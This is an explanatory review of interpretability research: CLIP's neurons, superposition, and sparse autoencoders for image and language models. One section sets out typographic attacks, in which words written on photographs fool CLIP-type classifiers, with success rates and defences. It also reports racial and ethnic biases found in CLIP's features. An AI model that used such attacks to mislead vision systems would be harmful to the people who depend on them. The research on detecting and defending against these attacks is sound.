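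What the group called the East Africa neuron behaved less consistently. Its strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium responses, which were much more common, were mostly to people's ethnicity. Goh and colleagues suggest that people's appearance is weaker evidence of a region than a flag but is present in far more pictures. A weaker response from a curve detector usually meant a less perfect curve, but here it means a different kind of evidence. Someone who saw only the top images would call this a neuron for African countries and miss that it responds mostly to people's appearance. The name "East Africa" is also doubtful, because the country name that activates the neuron most strongly is "Ghana", which is in West Africa.

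Other neurons combine subjects that have only a superficial link, such as similar spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues called such neurons conjoined. Each subject also brings in its own associations. The overlap might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart, or it might help the network pack many concepts into few neurons. The group did not rule out coincidence. If conjoined neurons are real, they fall between the two cases described earlier, neurons with a subtle common thread and neurons with two unrelated meanings.

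### Emotions as short sums

English has many more words for emotions than this layer has emotion neurons, yet CLIP can match pictures with the less common words too. To find out how, Goh and colleagues approximated the match between a picture and a text as

x · Wt,

where x lists the activations of the vision neurons, t is the language side's output for the text, and W is a table of weights. For a fixed text, Wt contains one weight for each vision neuron, so every text defines a direction in the vision layer.

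They calculated these weights for phrases such as "I am feeling bored", then used a method that favours small sets of neurons to find those that best distinguish one emotion from the others. "Bored" was roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy". In an invented example where both neurons have a weight of 1, a sleeping cat (relaxed 4, grumpy 0) and a scowling man (relaxed 0, grumpy 4) each score 4, while a student slumped over a textbook (relaxed 3, grumpy 3) scores 6.

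The formulas make the network look simpler than it is, because the method was designed to return short sums and the group removed by hand some neurons that respond to pairs of letters. As a check on each formula they presented, they artificially raised the leading neuron's activation on a blank picture, and the score for the emotion word went up.

Some of the sums were disturbing. "Pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture, and "confident" included one for overweight people. OpenAI also reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The lack of a fixed list was an advantage here, because an auditor might think of testing for racial bias in general but would be less likely to test whether the word "pressured" depends on Asian culture.

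### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds to both an object and its written name, writing the name on something else might fool the network. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. Handwritten labels on household objects often worked. To measure the effect, the researchers printed a word eight times at fixed positions on each of 1,000 test photographs and counted how often CLIP, with a linear classifier on top, chose the target class. Without the text, it had classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

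| Target class | Text on the photograph | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The group found three of these attacks by searching for neurons that respond to particular text, and the shark attack by searching the class names. The piggy bank neuron, for instance, also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. So the inventory led to predictions about mistakes nobody had yet observed, and several came true. This is better evidence that the entries matter than another set of top images would be, but it doesn't show that the attack works through that one neuron, because the same text also affects others.

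Kim and colleagues had already tested reliance on written words in their caption experiment, but they thought to do so because they had added the captions themselves. Nobody had set out to teach CLIP to read, and researchers found the weakness because they examined the network without a fixed list of concepts.

The attacks still work on many models. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) photographed objects next to handwritten notes and made each model choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the notes reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Accuracy for one of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 97.8% to 36.6%, so it chose the written word more often than the object. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that combines vision with a large language model, lost only 2.7 points.

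One comparison suggests that the written word does not erase the object. A CLIP image encoder scored 34% on its own, but the largest version of LLaVA, which passes the same encoder's activations to a language model, scored 85%. The language model must have been able to recover the object from those activations.

Other researchers have located much of the reading ability in attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that gather information from different places in the picture. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, learned a separate dictionary of features for each head. In some heads, the pictures that activate a feature look alike, while in others they share little except similar text, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". When the group directed the attention of the second kind of head away from the picture, accuracy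 under attack improved by up to 46.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most 1%. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, had switched off selected heads, at most about a tenth of the total, with smaller gains. *Dyslexify* also found that information about written words appears abruptly in the second half of the network, whereas information about objects builds up gradually.

These two studies intervened on the suspected parts, which Goh and colleagues had not done for the attacks. But they used vision transformers, so they do not show how the convolutional version of CLIP processes written text. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* reports that unrelated words and graphic symbols can also cause errors in such models, probably because pictures on the web contain so much branding.

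### The missing San Francisco neuron

OpenAI employees ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often recognise San Francisco, and sometimes even a neighbourhood such as Twin Peaks. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but did not find one, and they could not break the city down into a few meaningful neurons, such as "California" and "city", as they had done with boredom. OpenAI guessed that the information was somewhere in the activations, "either as a direction or as some other more complex manifold". Such a manifold would be a curved shape that no single direction captures.

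OpenAI's evidence for San Francisco is an anecdote with no accuracy figure, but CLIP's general ability to locate photographs has been measured. Radford and colleagues compared test photographs from around the world with a million others whose locations they knew, and assigned each test photograph the location of the most similar one. This placed 13.9% of the test photographs within one kilometre of their true location and 32.9% within 25 kilometres. The comparison uses the vision side's whole output, so it works whether or not any neuron stands for a place.

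A network could recognise a city that no single neuron detects. Suppose that a photograph of San Francisco raises each of the 2,560 neurons by a tenth of its standard deviation, and that the neurons otherwise vary independently. The shift would be too small to notice in any one neuron. But if each neuron is measured in units of its own standard deviation, the shifts add up to 256, while the standard deviation of the sum is only √2560, or about 51. The sum therefore moves by about five standard deviations, which is easy to detect. Real neurons are not independent and would not shift so evenly, but the example shows that a direction combining many neurons can represent a concept clearly even when no single neuron does.

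If the approximation from the emotion study holds, such a direction is easy to find, because the text "a photo taken in San Francisco" defines one. TCAV could find another. But as with the vertical rails, both methods require someone to think of San Francisco first. A direction found this way is also weak evidence about how the network organises the information, because a readout can combine many unrelated clues.

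Even if researchers named every neuron in the layer correctly, a neuron-by-neuron inventory would still miss San Francisco. Goh and colleagues could interpret 76% of the neurons, but that figure doesn't measure the share of CLIP's concepts they found, since nobody knows how many concepts exist only as combinations of neurons. There are probably a lot, because Goh and colleagues say that CLIP represents the vast majority of people it recognises with combinations of neurons rather than a neuron for each person.

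A concept's absence from the catalogue is also weak evidence that the network can't recognize it. The group found a neuron for New York but none for San Francisco, yet CLIP can recognize San Francisco and tell where in the city a photograph was taken. Which places get a neuron also varies between versions of CLIP. Every version the group examined had an Australia neuron, but some had no neuron for the United Kingdom and seemed to include it under Europe. This variation is a problem for the hope that one periodic table of features could serve many networks, at least if its entries are neurons.

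The case did not make neurons useless. In the group's experience they were still easier to interpret than random directions, as Bau and colleagues had found in AlexNet. But it gave researchers a reason to look for directions without having to name them first, which is what sparse autoencoders do. (In a language model, Anthropic later found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge this way.)

### Other ways to divide up CLIP

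Later researchers have not explained the San Francisco case directly. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) notes that a model's success at locating photographs does not show which visual information it used. *AddressCLIP* (2024) describes a version of CLIP that can find roughly the right area from street photographs when given the name of a San Francisco neighbourhood or street. But its makers had trained it further on addresses, so it is little help in working out what the original network had learned.

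In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied the last layer of a larger CLIP model from the same convolutional family that Goh and colleagues had used. The neurons in this layer reach the output through a set of attention heads, and each head applies its own weights to them, so one neuron can have a different effect through each head. Accuracy on a standard test fell from 70.7% to 66.9% when Bu and Gandelsman replaced each neuron's contribution with a single direction, but stayed at 70.7% when they used one direction for each pair of a neuron and a head.

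In one of their examples, a neuron responds to butterflies in general, but its effect through one head is strongest for clothing with butterflies on it. So even a neuron with a clear name can combine several narrower concepts. Many of the neuron-head pairs are still polysemantic, so they don't form a clean set of entries either. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that learned features are much more specific than a CLIP transformer's raw units, though those aren't the neurons Goh and colleagues studied.

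Neurons inside CLIP's vision transformers are harder to catalogue. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) traced each neuron's effect on the output through the later attention heads. The effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and it often combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. Many neurons also encoded the same concept, so when one was removed, others largely made up for it. Switching off one neuron at a time could therefore wrongly suggest that the network does not use the concept.

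The closest match to an entry for location came from a study of whole attention heads. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) collected a head's outputs for many pictures and compared them with a large pool of sentences. Their algorithm picks the sentence whose direction explains the most variance in the outputs, removes that direction, and repeats. For one head, the top sentences mentioned the Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul, and they labelled the head "Geo-locations". *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) also describes a location head.

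This fits OpenAI's guess that places are represented as directions, and it suggests that one head can hold many of those directions. But ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the sentences in the pool. If none of them mentions San Francisco, the city cannot appear in the head's description, even if the head distinguishes it well from other places.

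## Superposition and sparse dictionaries: learning features instead of listing them

Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, known as 4e:55, has several meanings and responds to both cats and cars. CLIP had no neuron for San Francisco, although it had the concept. Both cases make sense if networks store features as directions that share neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find those directions.

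### Three features in two neurons

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron. The network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, later layers can still distinguish the two.

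Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, with the directions (0.6, 0.8) for cats, (0.6, −0.8) for cars and (−1, 0) for lamps. Each direction has length one, and activations can be negative, as in a transformer's residual stream. A picture containing only the cat feature, at strength 10, produces the activations 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). To read a feature back, a later layer can multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, add the products and replace a negative total with zero. For the cat picture, the reading for "car" is 6 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.8 = −2.8, which becomes 0.

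| Present, each at strength 10 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Lamp reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 6 | −8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Lamp | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cat and car | 12 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Cat and lamp | −4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it activates equally for a cat and a car. The readings are still perfect when only one feature is present, but they are too low with two features and almost disappear with three. Larger layers have far more room. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

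### When superposition pays

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would arrive at such an arrangement through training. They invented features with random strengths x, had a small network compress them into fewer neurons, h = Wx, and trained it to recover the original strengths as

x′ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>Wx + b).

The columns of W are the features' directions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimized the squared errors, with each feature's error weighted by an importance the researchers assigned to it. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1.

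With two neurons for five features, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Storing an extra feature helps the network whenever that feature is present, but it also interferes with the others. At 90% sparsity, any two features occur together in only 1% of inputs, so they seldom distort each other. A feature that occurs alone can still produce false readings for absent ones. The cut-off sets negative false readings to zero, so they add no error, and a negative constant can remove small positive ones. Without the cut-off, the network never gains by storing more features than it has neurons. In experiments with one or two neurons, the network switched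 abruptly between dropping an extra feature and storing it in superposition.

This shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training and explains why rare features should be the ones that share neurons. But the researchers had put in the features by hand, and said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Storing features is also easier than computing with them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of tasks, a network needs more neurons to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

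### Older work on sparse codes

Mathematicians had long studied how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a shorter list of measurements. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces the learning of such sparse descriptions to 1996 work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who described small patches of photographs of natural scenes as sums of a few patterns from a learned set. Many of the patterns resembled the edges and stripes that excite cells in the visual cortex.

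Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied the idea to words in 2018. They found that the single vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings, and that sparse coding can recover those vectors. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, learned a dictionary of directions for a transformer. In 2022 Lee Sharkey and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew.

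Classical sparse coding runs a separate search for the best combination of patterns for each input. As Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, a sparse autoencoder replaces that search with a small network that computes the combination in one step. This is much faster, but the combination may be worse than what a full search would find.

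### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations x of one layer and has two parts. The encoder calculates how strongly each dictionary feature is present, and the decoder uses these strengths to rebuild the activations:

f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>(x − b))

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>f + b

The list f has one strength per dictionary feature, and there are usually more features than neurons. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one dictionary feature. The decoder adds these directions to a constant starting point b, which is often close to the average activations. Some versions also give each entry in f its own constant.

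Training adjusts both tables of weights and the constants to minimize

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty, which the researcher weights by choosing λ. The network under study does not change, and nobody labels any inputs.

For the same two-neuron layer, let b = (1, 1), and let the cat, car and lamp directions be both the dictionary and the encoder's weights. Suppose a photograph produces the activations (7.5, 8.5).

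1. Subtracting b leaves (6.5, 7.5).
2. The encoder calculates 6.5 × 0.6 + 7.5 × 0.8 = 9.9 for "cat", −2.1 for "car" and −6.5 for "lamp". After the cut-off, f = (9.9, 0, 0).
3. The decoder returns 9.9 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (6.94, 8.92).
4. The errors are 0.56 and −0.42, and their squares add up to 0.49.
5. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 9.9 = 4.95, so the loss is 5.44.

A dictionary containing the two neurons' own axes would rebuild the same activations exactly, with strengths of 6.5 and 7.5. Its loss would be 0.5 × 14 = 7, which is higher than the loss for the cat direction, so training would favor the cat direction. With λ = 0.1, however, the loss would be 1.48 for the cat direction and only 1.4 for the axes. Which dictionary training favors therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

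The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If the activations minus b are exactly (6, 8), the correct strength for "cat" is 10, but with λ = 1 the loss is lowest at 9.5, because reducing the strength slightly lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this with a TopK autoencoder, which needs no penalty because it keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The researcher sets the number of active entries directly by choosing k. For a cat of strength 10 and a car of strength 5, the encoder above would calculate 8.6 for "cat" and 2.2 for "car", so with k = 1 the description would leave out the car.

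Training could also halve an SAE's L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or using fewer features, by halving every feature strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Researchers commonly prevent this by resetting each decoder direction to length one during training, as *Llama Scope* (2024) describes.

### Decoder directions and concept activation vectors

A decoder direction and a concept activation vector (CAV) are both directions in a layer's activation space. A CAV has a name from the start, because a user chose the concept and collected the examples. An SAE is trained only on unlabelled activations, so someone has to work out what each decoder direction means after training.

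The simple kind of CAV, which subtracts the average activations for the counterexamples from the average for the concept, is the closest match to a decoder direction. Both describe how the activations change when the feature is present. A CAV made from the weights of a linear classifier describes how to detect the feature, as the encoder does, and its direction can be different when features overlap. Users compute each CAV separately, whereas an SAE learns all its directions together, so what one direction represents depends on the others.

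Mencattini and colleagues measured how much accuracy labels add. They trained SAEs on DINOv2, an image network from Meta that learns from pictures without labels or captions. For each class in a labelled photo dataset, they found the dictionary feature that detected it best and compared it with a linear probe trained on the labels. With a standard TopK dictionary, the best features reached 57.5% of the probes' F1 score, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses. This comparison favours the probes, because the SAE was not trained to match the annotators' categories. Still, anyone who already knows which concept to look for will probably do better with labels.

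An SAE can help when nobody knows what to look for. It might find San Francisco, or the vertical rails that Broden had no label for, without anyone thinking of them beforehand. Whether it will do so depends on three assumptions:

1. The network represents features as directions.
2. Only a few features are active at once.
3. The sparsest accurate reconstruction uses the network's own features.

### Are features directions?

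Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect features to be directions. A layer mostly multiplies and adds, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step. Older evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen".

The best-known counterexample is the days of the week. One direction can order them from Monday to Sunday, but it puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models arrange the days in a circle, which needs two dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its coordinates splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

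They found the circles with SAEs, by grouping dictionary features that point in similar directions. The sparsity penalty explains why a circle appears as a group of entries. Two entries at right angles are enough to describe a circle of radius 1, but a point on the circle halfway between them needs a strength of about 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. An entry that points straight at it needs a strength of only 1, so the penalty favours many entries spread around the circle over just two.

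To test whether the models use these circles, the group gave them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving the day's position on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations at that word. This is strong evidence that the plane matters as a whole. But days, months and years were the only clear cases the group found, and it could not tell whether other such features are rare or its method misses them.

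Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question how continuous the circle is. In Llama-3.1-8B, small changes to the activations had little effect near each of the seven days and much more in between. Explicit clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Seven dictionary entries would describe these states reasonably well, but a plain list would leave out their order, which matters for counting days.

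SAEs can still be useful when features are multidimensional. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that sparse coding can still find the local structure of these features. Researchers also found the circles using dictionaries. But with multidimensional features, one entry need not correspond to one feature, so the number of entries is a poor count of what a network represents.

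### Are only a few features active at once?

It is plausible that many features are rarely active. Most positions in photographs do not show a dog's head, and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. But some information is always relevant. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 entries on DINOv2 and allowed eight active entries per token. Most tokens represent one small patch of the picture. Three entries were active throughout the dataset, and they encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

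The researchers chose the limit of eight, so it does not measure how many features DINOv2 uses for a patch. An SAE returns a sparse description whether or not the original is sparse. If a patch has 20 features, some must be left out or share an entry.

Fel and colleagues also found pairs of entries with nearly opposite directions and opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts. Strengths in an SAE cannot be negative, so a scale from white to black takes up two entries. The group eventually proposed a different account, in which a patch is a mixture of typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. A concept is then a region around such an example.

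### Does the sparsest reconstruction recover the features?

This assumption has some mathematical support. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the activations determine the features, even if there are more features than neurons and nobody knows how many. One condition limits how many features any input can contain.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an SAE can fail to recover features when too many are present at once. They place three features at equal angles in two neurons and give them strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Even the SAE that is optimal in their analysis, which has no L1 penalty, returns 0.3, 0 and 0. They also prove that recovery becomes exact as features become so rare that almost every input contains at most one.

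Their example also shows a limit of any method that relies on sparsity. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activations unchanged. The strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore produce the same activations as the true strengths but use one fewer feature. A perfect search for the sparsest description would choose them and miss the third feature.

A different error, called absorption, arises when one feature always occurs with another. Suppose every mention of India activates two perpendicular features, "India" and "Asia", each with strength 1. Separate entries need a total strength of 2, but one entry that points midway between them needs only 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its penalty by including Asia in the India entry. The Asia entry then responds to Japan and Vietnam but not to India. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting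 compressed models* (2025) describes such an entry as "B except A", where B is the general concept and A the specific one. A person who looked at its top examples would label it "Asia" and probably not notice the exception.

Even if the sparsest description were correct, training might not find it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs 200 times on artificial data with known features, some of which occurred only together with others. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full set of features. The learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature, where 1 means the same direction and the test required 0.95. The SAEs also used about ten times as many active entries as the data contained. These runs covered ten of 165 planned settings, so the failure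 may not be general, but they show that a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary is right. (Dictionaries can also differ between training runs on the same network.)

### Back to the curve detectors

The early layers of InceptionV1 are a good test for SAEs, because researchers had already studied their neurons closely and knew of gaps in the family of curve detectors. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on five of these layers. For mixed3b, the layer with the ten curve neurons, the dictionary had eight entries for every neuron in the part of the layer that contains them. Most positions in a picture produce only weak activations, so Gorton sampled strong ones more often to save computing time.

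Gorton then repeated the test from the original study, using artificial curves with a range of orientations and radii. Some dictionary features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to orientations between those of the neurons, where no neuron responded strongly. This is good evidence because the original study had established both the test and the gaps before the dictionary existed.

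The dictionary also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The three features most closely related to this neuron were one detector for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher sparsity penalty. The feature for both orientations became weaker, and the two single-orientation features became stronger. This fits with the neuron holding two features in superposition, but it is not independent evidence because the penalty itself favours splitting.

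The SAE also split neurons with vague or confusing responses. One neuron responded to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the SAE split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur. It split another, which Olah's group had not been able to categorise, into detectors for gradual changes in brightness, contrasts in colour and complex stripe patterns.

Gorton applied several lessons from the neuron studies, such as looking at examples from ten levels of activation instead of only the top. But Gorton describes the paper as a very early report. It gives selected examples without reporting what share of dictionary entries are interpretable, and it does not test whether later layers use the new curve features. Calling these features "missing" is also somewhat doubtful, because orientation is continuous and a larger dictionary could probably place further entries between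 them. The SAE showed that the layer represents curves at orientations that no single neuron covers well, but the number of additional detectors may depend on the size of the dictionary.

### Dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2

Later studies applied SAEs to newer image networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores each unit of a CLIP transformer by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. Even in a dictionary with no more entries than the layer had units, about 90% of the entries scored higher than the original units, so the improvement does not come only from having more entries. In 1,000 comparisons of two sets of top images, people chose the higher-scoring set as more consistent 79% of the time. However, the original units are a weak baseline, because single coordinates of a residual stream need not mean anything.

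More consistent entries gave a less complete description of the activations. The SAE explained 31.3% of their variance with one active entry per picture, 66.8% with 20 and 74.9% with 50.

The same study tested whether the entries affect what a model does. The researchers showed LLaVA, which processes images with CLIP, a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised the strength of a "pencil" entry, the poem became more and more about pencils. Setting a "knife" entry to a negative value made LLaVA leave the knives out of its description of a photograph. These effects are causal, but the researchers set the entries to values that may never occur with ordinary pictures.

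Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used a more demanding test on CLIP and DINOv2. They matched dictionary features to attributes that people had marked in pictures, then made pairs of images that differed in only one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. A feature for striped bellies should respond only to the striped one. They allowed several features to match one attribute, because a dictionary may have one feature for stripes and another for bellies but none for the combination.

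Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their matched entries tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. A large dictionary offers more candidates, so some will match by chance or because they detect something that usually accompanies the attribute. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate size. They also report that the other measures they tried did not reliably distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one. Annotated lists were therefore still useful for checking SAEs, which were supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

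An ordinary SAE encodes each image patch separately, so shuffling the patches would not change its loss. But objects cover many neighbouring patches, and Mencattini and colleagues found that SAE dictionaries often split one object among several entries or miss patches inside it. They added a loss term that encourages neighbouring patches to share entries. This raised the score of the best TopK entries from 57.5% to 65.4% of the labelled probes' score, but made the reconstruction less accurate.

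The DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues contains some features that would be unlikely to appear on a list drawn up in advance. Some of the features that matter most for estimating depth respond to changes between fine and coarse texture, much like the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. The most important features for recognising objects often include one that the group calls an "Elsewhere" feature. When a picture contains a rabbit, this kind of feature is active almost everywhere except on the rabbit, and it stops being active when the researchers remove the rabbit. Someone who saw only where the feature was active would probably label it "background".

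## Dictionaries for language models, and how much they leave out

Researchers can check how much a language model's dictionary leaves out by prompting the model about a topic and then looking for the things it mentions in the dictionary, which they can't do with most image networks. In 2023 and 2024, dictionaries grew from a few thousand entries for tiny models to millions for commercial ones. Even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked entries for things the model could recite when prompted.

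### From one layer to GPT-4

For *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Some features responded to Arabic script and others to DNA sequences, and most did not behave much like any single neuron. Such a small model stores little information about the world, so some features only predicted a likely kind of word, such as a biology noun after "the" in a text about biology.

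In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. By an automated score, the features their autoencoders learned were much easier to interpret than single coordinates, random directions or features found by two older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. One feature responded only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". The label "apostrophes" would still be too broad, because other features responded to the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't".

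Nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A month after that paper, OpenAI researchers described a dictionary for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

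| Study | Model | Dictionary features | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Towards Monosemanticity* | One-layer transformer | 4,096 in the main dictionary | 8 billion activations |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | From half to eight times the width of the residual stream | 5 to 50 million activations from the Pile, a public text collection |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Text similar to part of Sonnet's own training data |
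| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion tokens |

Many of these features are dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Sonnet dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | About 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | About 12 million |

The largest dictionary therefore had eight times as many entries as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. The OpenAI group reduced the dead share to 7% in its GPT-4 dictionary by starting each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and adding a training term that made dead features reconstruct what the live ones had missed. The test for dead features is imperfect, since a feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would probably be counted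 as dead.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known entry in the 34-million-feature dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. When Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the group trained the dictionary only on text.

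CLIP had no neuron for San Francisco, but even the smallest Sonnet dictionary has a feature for it. The dictionary with 4 million features has two, and the one with 34 million has eleven that are more specific.

To test whether the bridge feature affects what Sonnet writes, the group held the feature at ten times its highest observed activation. Sonnet then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The group had chosen the feature's label by looking only at inputs that activate it, so the experiment could have contradicted the label. But the feature never reaches such a high activation on its own, so the result is weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary strengths.

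The bridge feature also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates the bridge feature is not about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reply in effect that the largest activations matter most for the model's behaviour. A breakdown of the feature's total output, like the one in the curve-detector study, would help here. Templeton and colleagues also found it hard to measure recall, or how reliably a feature responds to every text about its subject, which the curve-detector study had left out.

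Some entries would have been hard to list in advance. One responds to errors in code, including division by zero, invalid input and a misspelled variable in Python, C or Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the group raised this feature's activation on correct code, Sonnet predicted an error message.

### The missing London boroughs

To measure coverage, Templeton and colleagues needed concepts that Sonnet clearly had, such as London's boroughs. Sonnet can list all of them and name dozens of streets in many of them. The group gave the model a short text ending in the concept's name and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically mentioned the concept. In the dictionary of 34 million features, the group found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs,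 which left about 13 without one.

This method could miss a feature that ranks sixth or has a poor explanation. The reconstruction can also contain information about something that has no entry of its own, because several features can identify it together. In the group's example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

The test also required a human-made list of boroughs, without which the researchers could not have counted the missing ones. It doesn't measure how well the dictionary covers concepts that nobody has listed.

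### Why rare concepts are missing

Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 one-word names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each appeared in text like the dictionary's training data. More common names were more likely to have a feature, and the chance passed 50% at a similar frequency in every category. That frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, or roughly once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary.

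The counts contain some errors, since "lead" is also a verb. The dictionary's training text also resembled Sonnet's, so the result has two possible explanations. A rare concept may lack a feature because it seldom appeared in the autoencoder's training text or because it seldom appeared in Sonnet's.

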